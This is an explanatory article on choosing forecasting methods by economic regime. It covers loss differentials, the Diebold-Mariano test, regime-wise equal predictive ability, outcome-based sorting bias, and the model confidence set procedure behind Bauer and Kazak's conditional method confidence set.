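# Choosing the best forecasting methods for each economic regime: conditional model confidence sets

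## Comparing forecasts by their losses, and why the average can mislead

A conditional model confidence set is a statistical tool for choosing among forecasting methods when the best choice may depend on the state of the economy. Banks, regulators and central banks usually have several ways to forecast the same quantity, such as inflation or the likely size of a trading loss, and they commonly prefer the one with the smallest average past error. But a method with a small average error may do badly in a recession or a market crisis. The tool sorts past forecasts by regime, such as calm or crisis, and gives for each regime the methods whose performance is not statistically distinguishable from the best.

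Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, developed a procedure for choosing the best forecasting methods in each economic regime and applied it to the market risk stress tests that bank regulators require. They adapted the model confidence set, an older procedure that chooses the best methods by average performance. Both procedures build on the simpler problem of comparing two forecasts.

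### Losses, and how to collect them

A loss function assigns a number to a forecast and its outcome, with larger numbers for worse forecasts. The usual choice is squared loss, $(y-\hat y)^2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $\hat y$ the forecast. Absolute loss, $|y-\hat y|$, penalizes large misses less. Forecasters who care about the direction of the miss can use linex loss, $\exp(\alpha e)-\alpha e-1$ with $e=y-\hat y$. With $\alpha=1$, an outcome two units above the forecast gives a loss of 4.4, while an outcome two units below it gives a loss of 1.1.

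The loss on any one date is mostly luck, so a forecaster wants to know the expected loss, the mean over all possible outcomes, but nobody can observe it. In *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, Clark and McCracken (2010) describe the standard substitute, a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise. The forecaster pretends to stand at some past date, estimates the model on the data up to that date, forecasts the next value and records the loss, then moves forward one period and repeats the process. With 1,500 days of returns, she might use days 1 to 1,000 to forecast day 1,001, days 2 to 1,001 to forecast day 1,002, and so on until she has 500 losses to average.

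This is a rolling window, in which the estimation sample always has the same length and the oldest observation drops out as a new one comes in. Under a recursive scheme the sample would keep growing, and under a fixed scheme she would estimate the parameters only once. There is no agreed rule for how much data to hold back. A longer evaluation period gives more evidence about accuracy but leaves less data for estimation, and Clark and McCracken found published studies in which the ratio of evaluation to estimation observations ranged from 0.05 to 10.

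The losses from such an exercise depend on how the model is estimated as well as on its equations. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) therefore evaluate forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, an estimation procedure and a choice of estimation window. A good model can forecast badly if its parameters are imprecisely estimated or drift over time. For example, a correct model with many parameters would have a lower expected squared loss than a simple but wrong rival if data were unlimited. With 1,000 observations, however, the errors in its many estimates may add more to the loss than the rival's mistake does. The window matters because old data may describe an economy that has since changed. By this definition, a volatility model estimated on 500 days and the same model estimated on 1,000 days are different methods, and Bauer and Kazak treat them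 as such in their comparison.

Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, point out that when one model contains the other as a special case, a test of accuracy at the true parameter values can favour the larger model even though the smaller one has the lower mean squared error in the sample at hand. Giacomini and White (2006), the published version of the method-based approach, avoids this with a theory in which estimation error does not vanish as forecasts accumulate, which requires the estimation window to stay finite.

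### Better, or only luckier?

For two methods, the natural thing to study is the loss differential,

$$d_t = L_{1,t}-L_{2,t},$$

the loss of method 1 minus the loss of method 2 for the same forecast date. A negative value means that method 1 did better on that date. Taking the difference has a practical benefit as well, because a shock that raises both losses by the same amount cancels out.

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The survey forecast has a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bond forecast 1.92. One of the two will have the lower error in practically any sample, even if their expected losses are identical, so we cannot tell from these two figures alone whether the survey forecast is better or merely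 lucky.

A hypothesis test replaces that judgement with a rule. The null hypothesis is equal expected loss, $E(d_t)=0$, and the test rejects it when the data lie too far from what it implies. The size of the test is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, which researchers usually set at 5 percent. Its power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. The test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 uses the statistic

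$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\bar d)},$$

the mean loss differential divided by its estimated standard error. If the null holds, and if the differential has a constant mean, a finite variance and a stable pattern of dependence over time, this ratio follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level then rejects when the ratio falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96.

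In the inflation example, $\bar d = 1.80-1.92=-0.12$. Suppose there are 100 forecasts and the differentials are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ and the statistic is −1.2, which could easily arise by chance. With 400 forecasts and the same averages, the standard error halves, the statistic becomes −2.4, and the test rejects.

The test's power also increases with the sample size. If the true difference were −0.12, the test would detect it about 22 percent of the time with 100 forecasts and 67 percent of the time with 400. So a failure to reject is weak evidence that two methods are equally good, and often it means only that the sample was short.

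Loss differentials on neighbouring dates tend to be similar, so 400 of them carry less information than 400 independent draws. If the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent dates, 0.25 between dates two apart, and continues to halve with each further date, the correct standard error is about 1.7 times the naive one, which assumes independence, and the ratio shrinks from −2.4 to −1.4. Diebold therefore calls for a standard error that allows for this correlation. Bauer and Kazak's introductory example has the variance in the denominator of the ratio, but the statistic they use later has the square root of the variance, which gives it the standard normal limit.

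### Twenty methods make 190 pairs

A bank rarely has only two candidates. With $m$ methods there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the 20 methods in Bauer and Kazak's application make 190. If all 20 are equally good and the bank tests every pair at the 5 percent level, it should expect 9.5 false rejections. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be $1-0.95^{190}$, or more than 99.9 percent. Each method appears in 19 of the pairs, so the tests are dependent, which lowers this chance somewhat but leaves it far above 5 percent.

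The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among several tests. In forecast comparison, Bauer and Kazak describe a false rejection as throwing out a method that has the smallest expected loss. The crudest way to control the rate is to divide the 5 percent equally among the 190 tests, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.65. Each test then has less power, and with 400 forecasts the chance of detecting the inflation difference falls from 67 percent to about 11 percent. Much of the appeal of confidence sets for methods is that they control false eliminations without running all the pairwise tests.

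### What an average hides

So far, every comparison has concerned only the mean of the loss differential over all dates. Bauer and Kazak's motivating example shows how little we may learn from that mean.

A risk manager has two methods for forecasting how much a portfolio might lose tomorrow, both based on a GARCH model. In this model, tomorrow's variance is a constant plus fractions of today's squared return and today's variance, so turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. The return is the volatility multiplied by a random shock. One method assumes the shocks are normally distributed, and the other assumes they follow a Student-t distribution rescaled to have the same variance. The Student-t distribution has fatter tails, which make extreme shocks more common. With five degrees of freedom, a typical value, a shock beyond four standard deviations occurs about once in 280 draws, compared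 with about once in 16,000 under the normal distribution.

In the example, the true shocks are normal when the market is calm and fat-tailed when it is in crisis, so each method is wrong part of the time. Suppose the manager needs the threshold that losses should exceed on one day in a hundred. Given the same volatility forecast, the normal method sets it at 2.33 standard deviations, which is too low in a crisis, and the Student-t method sets it at 2.61, which is higher than necessary in calm times.

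The manager does not see the true state, but a regulator reports it with some error. Bauer and Kazak assume that the reports are accurate enough to preserve the ranking of the methods, so the normal method has the smaller expected loss when the regulator reports calm, and the Student-t method does when the regulator reports a crisis. A manager who knew this would switch methods according to the report. If she instead runs a Diebold-Mariano test on all dates together, with enough data she will find the method that is better on average and use it even in the regime where it is worse.

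She may also find nothing at all. Let $d_t$ be the loss of the normal method minus the loss of the Student-t method, and let the regulator report a crisis on one day in five:

$$E(d_t\mid \text{calm})=-0.1,\qquad E(d_t\mid \text{crisis})=+0.4,$$
$$E(d_t)=0.8\times(-0.1)+0.2\times 0.4=0.$$

The methods differ in both regimes, but their expected losses are equal on average. The null of the average test is therefore true, so more data will not help it detect the differences, and any rejection would be a false positive. Suppose a sample has 500 days, 400 of them calm, and the loss differentials are independent with a standard deviation of 1 within each regime. If the sample means equal their expected values, separate tests give statistics of −2.0 on the calm days and 4.0 on the crisis days, which both reject at the 5 percent level, while the average test gives a statistic of exactly zero.

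The average can mislead even when the differences don't cancel exactly. If crises made up only one day in ten, the average would be −0.05 and would favour the normal method, even though that method still does worse by 0.4 on crisis days.

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, derive the same kind of cancellation from a different source. In their example, a variable helps to predict the outcome in only one of two equally likely states. One forecaster always uses the variable and another never does. Leaving estimation error aside, the first forecaster's advantage in one state equals her disadvantage in the other, so their average losses are equal. They found something similar in US data for 1966 to 2011. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates forecast the excess return on shares over safe assets better than a simple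 historical mean did, but only when economic growth was low, and a test of average performance did not detect this advantage.

The pattern also appears outside finance. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, forecast 216 US economic series one quarter ahead from 1985 to 2018. They compared a factor model, which condenses about a hundred series into five common factors, with a simple autoregression, which uses only a series' own past. Over the whole period the two were practically tied. The factor model had the smaller error for 49.5 percent of the series, and the median ratio of its error to the autoregression's was 1.000. But in expansions the factor model did better for only 38.9 percent of the series, with a median ratio of 1.009, while in recessions it did better for 62.0 percent, with a median ratio of 0.953. These shares come from a single sample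 and partly reflect luck, especially because the period contains few recession quarters.

Changes in relative performance can also make the average test unreliable. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, study loss differentials whose mean shifts over calendar time, as it would if a long calm period gave way to a long crisis. The usual standard error then includes the shift in the mean as if it were noise, which makes it far too large. In large samples, the size of the Diebold-Mariano test falls to zero instead of the intended 5 percent, and the test can also lose power. Harvey and colleagues correct the standard error by measuring deviations from a local mean. Their test still compares average accuracy, however, and if two forecasts are equal on average while the mean differential varies, each must be better at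 some point in the sample.

The obvious response is to split the losses by regime, and Diebold had already suggested letting the expected loss differential depend on the business cycle. But splitting creates two problems. First, a rare regime leaves few observations. If the crisis difference in the calculation above had been 0.1 instead of 0.4, a test on 100 crisis days would have detected it only about 17 percent of the time. Second, it increases the number of comparisons. With 20 methods, two regimes double the number of pairs from 190 to 380. Picking the method with the lowest average loss in each regime would ignore both problems. A forecaster needs to know which methods the evidence can rule out in each regime, and with what confidence.

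## What equal performance within a regime means, and what counts as a regime

When performance depends on the state of the economy, two methods can be equally good in more than one sense. They may have the same expected loss on average, in every regime, or given everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast. Two methods can be equal in one of these senses but not in another.

### Four hypotheses

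As before, $d_t$ is the loss of method 1 minus the loss of method 2. Day $t$ is when the forecaster makes both forecasts; she learns the losses later, when the outcome arrives. Let $S_t$ be the regime on day $t$, one of $K$ mutually exclusive regimes that each have positive probability. Let $\mathcal F_t$ be everything she knows on day $t$, including the regime.

| Hypothesis | Condition |
|---|---|
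| Equal predictive ability on average | $E(d_t)=0$ |
| Equal predictive ability given all information | $E(d_t\mid\mathcal F_t)=0$ at every date |
| Regime-wise equal predictive ability | $E(d_t\mid S_t=l)=0$ for $l=1,\dots,K$ |
| Method 1 at least as good in every regime | $E(d_t\mid S_t=l)\le 0$ for $l=1,\dots,K$ |

The condition on all information comes from Giacomini and White, who take it to mean that the forecaster cannot predict from what she knows today which of the two forecasts will be more accurate.

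Equality given all information implies equality in every regime, which in turn implies equality on average. Both steps hold because an average of zeros is zero:

$$E(d_t\mid S_t=l)=E\bigl[E(d_t\mid\mathcal F_t)\mid S_t=l\bigr],\qquad E(d_t)=\sum_{l=1}^{K}P(S_t=l)\,E(d_t\mid S_t=l).$$

The first equation requires the regime to be part of $\mathcal F_t$. If the forecaster learns the regime only later, two methods can be equally good given everything she knows and still perform differently within a regime.

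Neither implication holds in reverse. In the earlier GARCH example, the expected differential was −0.1 on calm days and +0.4 on crisis days, which made up one day in five. The average was therefore zero, so equality held on average but not within each regime.

For the other case, suppose the expected differential is zero on calm days. On crisis days it is +0.3 if the market fell the day before and −0.3 if it rose, and each happens half the time. The mean over crisis days is zero, so regime-wise equality holds. But a manager who checks yesterday's return can use the Student-t method after a fall and the normal method after a rise. Her expected loss is then 0.15 lower per crisis day than if she used either method throughout.

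Whether two methods perform equally in every regime therefore depends on how the regimes are divided. If the methods differ under a coarse division, they also differ under any finer division of the same regimes, because the mean difference in performance in a coarse regime is an average of the mean differences in its parts. But methods that perform equally under a coarse division may still differ under a finer one.

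The hypothesis that method 1 is at least as good as method 2 in every regime is one-sided. Equality in every regime implies it, and it implies that method 1 is at least as good on average. If it holds and the two methods are equal on average, they must be equal in every regime, because there are no positive differentials to cancel a negative one. In the GARCH example, the hypothesis fails whichever method we call method 1, because each method is worse in some regime.

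With finitely many regimes, we can restate regime-wise equality in a form that is easy to test. Let $\mathbf 1\{S_t=l\}$ be an indicator that equals one in regime $l$ and zero otherwise. Then

$$E(d_t\mid S_t)=\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{S_t=l\}\,E(d_t\mid S_t=l),\qquad E\bigl[d_t\,\mathbf 1\{S_t=l\}\bigr]=P(S_t=l)\,E(d_t\mid S_t=l).$$

Exactly one indicator equals one on any date, so $E(d_t\mid S_t)=0$ holds with certainty only if the mean is zero in every regime. Because each $P(S_t=l)$ is positive, this is the same as $E[d_t\mathbf 1\{S_t=l\}]=0$ for every $l$. In the GARCH example, these expectations are $0.8\times(-0.1)=-0.08$ and $0.2\times0.4=+0.08$. They sum to zero, as the average hypothesis requires, but neither is zero.

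The argument fails for a continuous variable such as volatility. Any exact value has probability zero, so the loss difference multiplied by the indicator for that value has mean zero, however much the methods differ there.

### The best methods in a regime

With more than two methods, write $\mu^l_{ij}$ for the expected loss of method $i$ minus that of method $j$ in regime $l$. Bauer and Kazak define the set of best methods in the regime as

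$$\mathcal M^{l,*}=\{\,i:\ \mu^l_{ij}\le 0\ \text{ for every method } j\,\}.$$

It contains the method with the lowest expected loss in that regime, together with any that tie with it. Replacing the regime means with overall means gives the set of best methods on average. The two sets can have nothing in common, as in this example with 80 percent calm days and 20 percent crisis days:

| Method | Expected loss, calm | Expected loss, crisis | Average |
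|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.60 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.68 |
| C | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.38 |

If method A is best in calm times and method B is best in crises, method C can still be best on average because it is never far behind. A bank that kept only the best average method would then discard the best method for each regime. This can happen only with three or more methods, because with two, a method that was worse in every regime would also be worse on average. If some method is among the best in every regime, the methods that are best on average are exactly those that are among the best in every regime.

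These are expected losses of methods, so they include the loss from estimation error. In the earlier example from Odendahl and colleagues, a variable helps to predict the outcome in only one of two states. Suppose that, before estimation error, using the variable lowers the expected loss by 0.3 in that state and raises it by 0.3 in the other. If estimating its coefficient adds 0.1 to the loss in both states, the advantage shrinks to 0.2 and the disadvantage grows to 0.4. If estimation adds 0.35, the method that uses the variable is worse in both states, even though the variable matters in one of them.

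The definition also requires the ranking of methods to stay the same whenever a regime returns. Bauer and Kazak allow the size of the expected differentials to change over time, but not their sign. If the normal method were best in one crisis and the Student-t method in the next, because the crises differed in kind, there would be no single set of best methods for the "crisis" regime. Whoever defines the regimes therefore has to group periods in which the methods rank the same way.

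### Sorting by the outcome

A manager who worries about crises would be mistaken to compare her methods only on days when the market fell sharply, because she would be selecting the forecasts by what happened afterwards. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that such comparisons can be badly misleading.

In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a signal $\mu$ with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3, both normal with mean zero. A perfect forecaster knows the signal and forecasts $\mu$. An unconditional forecaster always forecasts zero. An extremist also knows the signal but forecasts $\mu + 2.5$.

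| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\mu$ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | $\mu+2.5$ | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all 10,000 outcomes the extremist is by far the worst, but on the largest 5 percent she beats the perfect forecaster. This is because very large outcomes are mostly due to noise, which nobody could have forecast. The signal behind an outcome $y$ averages only $y/3$. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, so the perfect forecaster's predictions for them average 0.69, which is 1.38 too low. The extremist's predictions average 3.19, which is only 1.13 too high.

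Sorting by anything the forecasters knew beforehand does not have this effect. Given the signal, the expected squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and $0.67+2.5^2=6.92$ for the extremist. The gap of 6.25 is the same for every value of the signal, so it is also the gap in any regime the two could have identified in advance. More generally, no forecast based on the same information has a lower expected squared error than the conditional mean, and this remains true after averaging over a regime known in advance.

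The bias also creates a bad incentive. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a catastrophe gains by exaggerating its probability, because nobody checks her false alarms. The paper recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Competing methods need to be judged on the same dates, but grouping by each method's own forecast could select different dates for each. A bank could avoid this by using one benchmark volatility forecast to define the regimes for every method.

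Sometimes the large outcomes themselves are what matter. In that case Lerch and colleagues recommend changing the loss function and keeping all the dates. For methods that forecast a whole probability distribution, one such loss is

$$\int_{r}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $r$ marks where the large outcomes begin. It penalizes a forecaster who puts too much probability on large outcomes even on days when none occurs. With $r=1.64$, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, so the correct ranking returns.

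### Recession dates

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, sets the official US recession dates and announces them late. It announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, so anyone choosing a forecasting method in the meantime could not have used that date.

A comparison sorted by official dates can show which method did better in the months that the committee later classified as recessions, which may help explain why a method fails. It does not provide a rule for choosing a method today, because the committee has not yet classified the current month.

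Another difficulty arises when the target is output growth. The committee uses output and employment to date recessions, so sorting months by its dates partly sorts them by the outcome. A method that always forecasts low growth would look good in recessions for the same reason that the extremist did. Comparing the methods in expansions too is a useful check, because such a method's forecasts would tend to be too low there.

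Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018), in *Predicting Relative Forecasting Performance*, supplement the official dates with two timelier indicators. One signals a recession if industrial production has declined on average over the past six months, and the other if unemployment exceeded 6 percent in the previous month. Both have very low correlations with the paper's other indicators of the state of the economy, and the unemployment measure's correlations are negative, perhaps because unemployment can stay high long after output recovers. A confidence set for "unemployment above 6 percent" is valid for that condition, but it is not a confidence set for recessions.

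Data revisions can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. An indicator that uses only past months may still include corrections that statisticians made years later. A usable regime has to be computed from the figures available on the forecast date.

### Hidden regimes

Some researchers prefer to let the data reveal the regimes. Fossati (2018), in *A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework*, models the loss differential itself as

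$$d_t=\mu_{s_t}+\sigma_{s_t}u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is noise and $s_t$ is a hidden state that equals 0 or 1. The probability of changing state depends only on the current state. The null hypothesis is $\mu_0=\mu_1=0$, meaning that the methods are equally good in both hidden states.

He applied the test to 96 forecasts of US output growth, one for each quarter from 1987 to 2010. The benchmark model used only past growth, and the competing model added an index of economic activity and an estimated probability of recession. The average test did not reject equal accuracy, but the hidden-state test did. In one state, which lasted about two quarters at a time, the competing model's squared error was lower by an average of 24.72 (standard error 6.10). In the other state, the difference was −0.06 (standard error 0.42).

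Separate tests using the official dates also favoured the rival in recessions and found no difference in expansions, so it is unlikely that the rival was merely pessimistic. However, the hidden state in which the rival did better covered the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09 but not that of 2001. Fossati also attributes the recession result to just four observations.

A state inferred from the loss differentials is in effect a label for the periods when one method did better. Finding such a state is evidence that the performance gap varies over time, but it does not identify which observable condition a forecaster should look for.

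She could try to exploit the state's persistence. By Fossati's estimates, the rival's expected advantage next quarter is $0.48\times24.72-0.52\times0.06\approx 11.8$ if its good state holds now, and about 0.4 otherwise. However, she would have to infer the current state from outcomes that arrive with a delay, and the estimated probability that the good state continues, 0.48, has a standard error of 0.25. A hidden-state model is more useful when fitted to other data available at the time. "The estimated probability of recession exceeds one half" is then an ordinary observed regime, whether or not a recession is under way.

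Extreme losses can also look like a separate regime. Odendahl and colleagues warn that if the loss differential has fat tails but no switching, a model that switches between two normal distributions may still fit it better than a single normal distribution, so standard tests for switching reject too often. Fossati's test allows the variance to differ between states even under the null hypothesis, which should reduce this problem. Still, a state with four observations and a variance about 14 times that of the other is hard to distinguish from a few outliers.

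### A threshold of unknown location

Between a fixed regime and a hidden one lies the case in which the forecaster can observe the relevant variable but does not know where to divide it. Odendahl and colleagues use the model

$$d_t=\mu+\theta\,\mathbf 1\{S_t\ge\gamma\}+u_t,$$

where $S_t$ is now a continuous variable, such as economic growth, and $\gamma$ is an unknown threshold. The expected differential is $\mu$ below the threshold and $\mu+\theta$ above it, and the null hypothesis is that both coefficients are zero.

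If the researcher fixes $\gamma$ in advance, it defines two ordinary regimes. If she searches for it, the usual critical values no longer apply, because under the null hypothesis there is no threshold to find and the largest statistic among many splits will often be large by chance. Odendahl and colleagues compute a statistic for each candidate threshold, combine them by taking the maximum or an average, and simulate how large the result would be if the null were true. They search only between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the variable, so the method cannot isolate a crisis that covers 5 percent of dates.

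Their forecasts of US industrial production show why the threshold's location matters. The regime variable is a Chicago Federal Reserve index of financial conditions, in which zero is average and higher values mean tighter conditions. Adding new orders for durable goods to a simple autoregression did not significantly change its accuracy in months when the index was above zero (test statistic 0.26). Above the estimated threshold of 0.767, which only 16 percent of months reached, the statistic was 2.17 in favour of adding new orders.

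The usual critical value of 1.96 makes that second figure look significant, but 1.96 is too low here because the split was chosen using the same data. The simulated critical values correct for the search for a split when testing whether there is any difference, but they do not make the two groups of months regimes fixed in advance. To build a confidence set for each side, a careful forecaster would estimate the threshold on one stretch of data and compare the methods on a later one.

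### Regimes reported with error

Even a timely regime may be wrong some of the time. The assumption by Bauer and Kazak that the regulator's errors preserve the ranking of the methods puts a limit on how often the reports can be wrong. Let $q$ be the share of reported crisis days on which there really is a crisis, and suppose the report carries no other information about the losses. Then

$$E(d_t\mid\text{reported crisis})=q\,E(d_t\mid\text{true crisis})+(1-q)\,E(d_t\mid\text{true calm}).$$

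Suppose the differentials of +0.4 and −0.1 belong to the true states. The Student-t method is better on reported crisis days if $0.4q-0.1(1-q)$ is positive, which requires $q$ to exceed 20 percent. If true crises make up 20 percent of all days, $q$ exceeds 20 percent for any report that is better than guessing. If they make up 10 percent and $q$ is 15 percent, the report is informative, but the normal method is better whatever the regulator reports.

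Errors also shrink the differences. Suppose true and reported crises each make up 20 percent of days, with $q=0.6$. Then one in ten reported calm days is really a crisis day. The expected differentials fall to +0.20 on reported crisis days and −0.05 on reported calm days, half their true sizes, so detecting them with the same power takes about four times as many observations. Smaller errors do less harm. In simulations by Odendahl and colleagues, their threshold test kept very good power when the noise in the regime variable had a standard deviation one quarter that of the variable itself.

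A comparison by reported regime is still valid. The manager sees the report and not the true state, so she needs to know which method is best given the report. But that method is not necessarily best in true crises, and two methods that tie on reported crisis days may not tie in true crises.

### How much relative accuracy varies in practice

The broadest evidence comes from Granziera and Sekhposyan, who forecast US industrial production and inflation one month and one year ahead. They added 117 economic variables, one at a time, to an autoregression estimated on the latest ten years of data, and evaluated the forecasts from March 1970 to January 2016. Tests of average performance rarely found a difference, and when they did, the simple autoregression was usually better. For inflation, adding a price-adjusted measure of the money supply significantly improved on the simple autoregression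 over the full period, but only at the one-year horizon. No other variable did so at either horizon.

Tests that conditioned on the business cycle, financial conditions, uncertainty or past relative performance rejected equality much more often. The larger models did better in turbulent times in most cases. With so many tests, some of these rejections must be false. Correcting for the number of tests left substantially fewer rejections, but still many more than in the average tests. Granziera and Sekhposyan also used the conditioning variables to choose between forecasts for later dates, and accuracy improved substantially in many cases, especially at the longer horizon. This improvement is stronger evidence than a rejection in the sample that revealed the pattern, although they used revised data.

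The evidence on share returns is weaker. In *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020) forecast the annual excess return on US shares from 1940 to 2017, with stock-market volatility as the regime variable. They compared nine predictors with the historical mean return. The long-term government bond yield and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates both did significantly worse than the mean when volatility was high and slightly better when it was low. The test of average performance found no difference for either. Their framework allows the regime variable to come from the same period as the outcome. A forecaster could not use volatility measured that way because it would not yet be known, and because volatility is high during market crashes, sorting by it would come close to sorting by the outcome.

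In the 2021 version, Odendahl and colleagues replaced volatility with economic growth, and the advantage they found at low growth was small too. Over 552 monthly forecasts, using the interest-rate gap lowered the mean squared error by 4.8 percent when growth was below the estimated threshold and raised it by 4.1 percent when growth was above it, though that increase was not statistically significant on its own. The average test had a p-value of 0.57, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the three threshold tests. The low-growth periods included 148 months outside official recessions, which a recession indicator would have missed. But the growth series was a 2021 estimate, so it was not available at the time of the forecasts.

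The two versions are hard to reconcile because one finds that the interest-rate gap helps in quiet markets and the other finds that it helps when growth is low, which is when markets tend to be volatile. The conflict may come from differences in data frequency and sample period, or from chance. The later version tests seven predictors, and dividing a 5 percent error rate among them would require a p-value below about 0.007 for each. None of its threshold tests of relative accuracy has a p-value that low.

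## The model confidence set for average performance

In *The Model Confidence Set*, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) proposed a way to compare the average performance of many methods without testing every pair. Their procedure starts with all the methods and drops them one at a time until it detects no difference among the rest. In large samples, there is at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, that the remaining methods include every best method. Bauer and Kazak's regime-wise sets inherit this procedure's strengths and weaknesses.

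### The procedure

Let $\mathcal M^0$ be a finite set of candidate methods. The target is $\mathcal M^*$, the set of all candidates with the lowest expected loss over all dates.

The procedure combines an equivalence test $\delta$ with an elimination rule $e$. The test's null hypothesis is that all methods in any given group $\mathcal M$ have the same expected loss. We write $\delta_{\mathcal M}=1$ if the test rejects, and $e_{\mathcal M}$ for the method that the rule would then drop.

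1. Start with all the candidates, $\mathcal M=\mathcal M^0$.
2. Test at level $\alpha$ whether all methods in $\mathcal M$ are equally good.
3. If the test does not reject, stop and report $\mathcal M$ as the confidence set $\widehat{\mathcal M}$. If it rejects, drop $e_{\mathcal M}$ and return to step 2.

With 20 candidates, this takes at most 19 tests. If only one method remains, there is nothing to compare it with, so the set is never empty.

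### Why it works in large samples

Hansen and colleagues require three things of the test and the rule, for every group $\mathcal M$ of candidates, as the number of forecasts grows:

- **Level:** if the methods in $\mathcal M$ are equally good, the probability that the test rejects is at most $\alpha$ in the limit.
- **Power:** if they are not equally good, the probability that the test rejects tends to one.
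- **Elimination:** if they are not equally good, the probability that the rule picks a member of $\mathcal M^*$ tends to zero.

The theorem says that, under these conditions,

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}P(\mathcal M^*\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal M})\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad \lim_{n\to\infty}P(i\in\widehat{\mathcal M})=0\ \text{ for every } i\notin\mathcal M^*.$$

To prove the first part, consider the first time the procedure drops a best method. Until then it has dropped only worse ones, so the current group still contains all of $\mathcal M^*$. Either the group also contains a worse method, or it is exactly $\mathcal M^*$. Adding up the possibilities gives

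$$P(\mathcal M^*\not\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal M})\ \le\sum_{\mathcal M\supsetneq\mathcal M^*}P(e_{\mathcal M}\in\mathcal M^*)\;+\;P(\delta_{\mathcal M^*}=1).$$

Each of the finitely many terms in the sum tends to zero by the elimination condition, so the sum does too. The last term is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, which the level condition bounds by $\alpha$.

For the second part, take any group that contains all the best methods and at least one worse one. The power and elimination conditions imply that, with probability tending to one, the test rejects and the rule picks a worse method to remove. There are finitely many such groups, so with probability tending to one this happens at every step until only $\mathcal M^*$ is left.

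The first part of the proof does not use the power condition. A test with low power leaves too many methods in the set, but it does not increase the risk of removing the best ones.

The proof also shows why errors do not accumulate over the sequence of tests. Suppose 4 of 20 methods tie for best. In a large sample, the procedure correctly rejects 16 times, dropping one inferior method each time, and then tests whether the remaining four are equally good. This is the first true hypothesis it tests, and the probability of rejecting it is at most 5 percent. The procedure stops if the test does not reject. After a rejection, it may drop more of the four, but this does not raise the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of dropping at least one best method.

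If only one method is best, every hypothesis the procedure tests is false, and testing stops once all the other methods have been dropped, so the probability that $\widehat{\mathcal M}$ equals $\mathcal M^*$ tends to one. In *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, Bauer (2025) points out that $\alpha$ therefore means different things when one method is best and when several are tied. A 95 percent set keeps a unique best method with probability tending to 100 percent, but it may keep all the tied methods only 95 percent of the time, and the forecaster does not know which case applies.

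A simulation by Hansen and colleagues illustrates this convergence. They compared 12 regression models by a measure of fit that penalizes extra variables, so that one model was best. That model was in their 90 percent set in practically every sample. When the variables were weakly correlated, a model with one superfluous variable stayed in the set in 57 percent of samples with 50 observations, 40 percent with 100 and 21 percent with 500.

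### Two ways to measure the differences

Hansen and colleagues offer two statistics, both built from ratios like the one in the Diebold-Mariano test. Let $\bar d_{ij}$ be method $i$'s sample average loss minus method $j$'s, and let $\bar d_{i\cdot}$ be method $i$'s sample average loss minus the average over all methods still in $\mathcal M$. Dividing each difference by its estimated standard error gives the ratios $t_{ij}$ and $t_{i\cdot}$.

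| | Test statistic | Method to drop if the test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum t-statistic | $T_{\max}=\max_i t_{i\cdot}$ | the $i$ with the largest $t_{i\cdot}$ |
| Range statistic | $T_R=\max_{i,j}\lvert t_{ij}\rvert$ | the $i$ with the largest $\max_j t_{ij}$ |

The maximum t-statistic tests whether any method is clearly worse than the group average, and the range statistic tests whether any method is clearly worse than another.

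Suppose methods A, B and C have average losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. The standard error of the difference is 0.1 between A and B, and 0.2 between C and either of the others. The pairwise t-ratios are 1.0 for B against A, 2.5 for C against A and 2.0 for C against B. The range statistic is the largest of these, 2.5, and its rule would drop C. C also has the largest t-statistic against the group average. Its loss is 0.3 above the average of 1.2, and the standard error of that excess is 0.13, so the statistic is 2.3.

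The normal critical values don't apply to either statistic, because the largest of several ratios is often large by chance. For the range statistic with three methods, the 5 percent critical value is at most about 2.4, so the test rejects and drops C. With two methods left, the critical value falls to 1.96 and the ratio of 1.0 is too small to reject, so the confidence set is {A, B}.

With 20 methods whose losses are independent and equally variable, the first critical value would be about 3.54. In practice the value depends on how the losses are correlated, and Hansen and colleagues estimate it by resampling the data.

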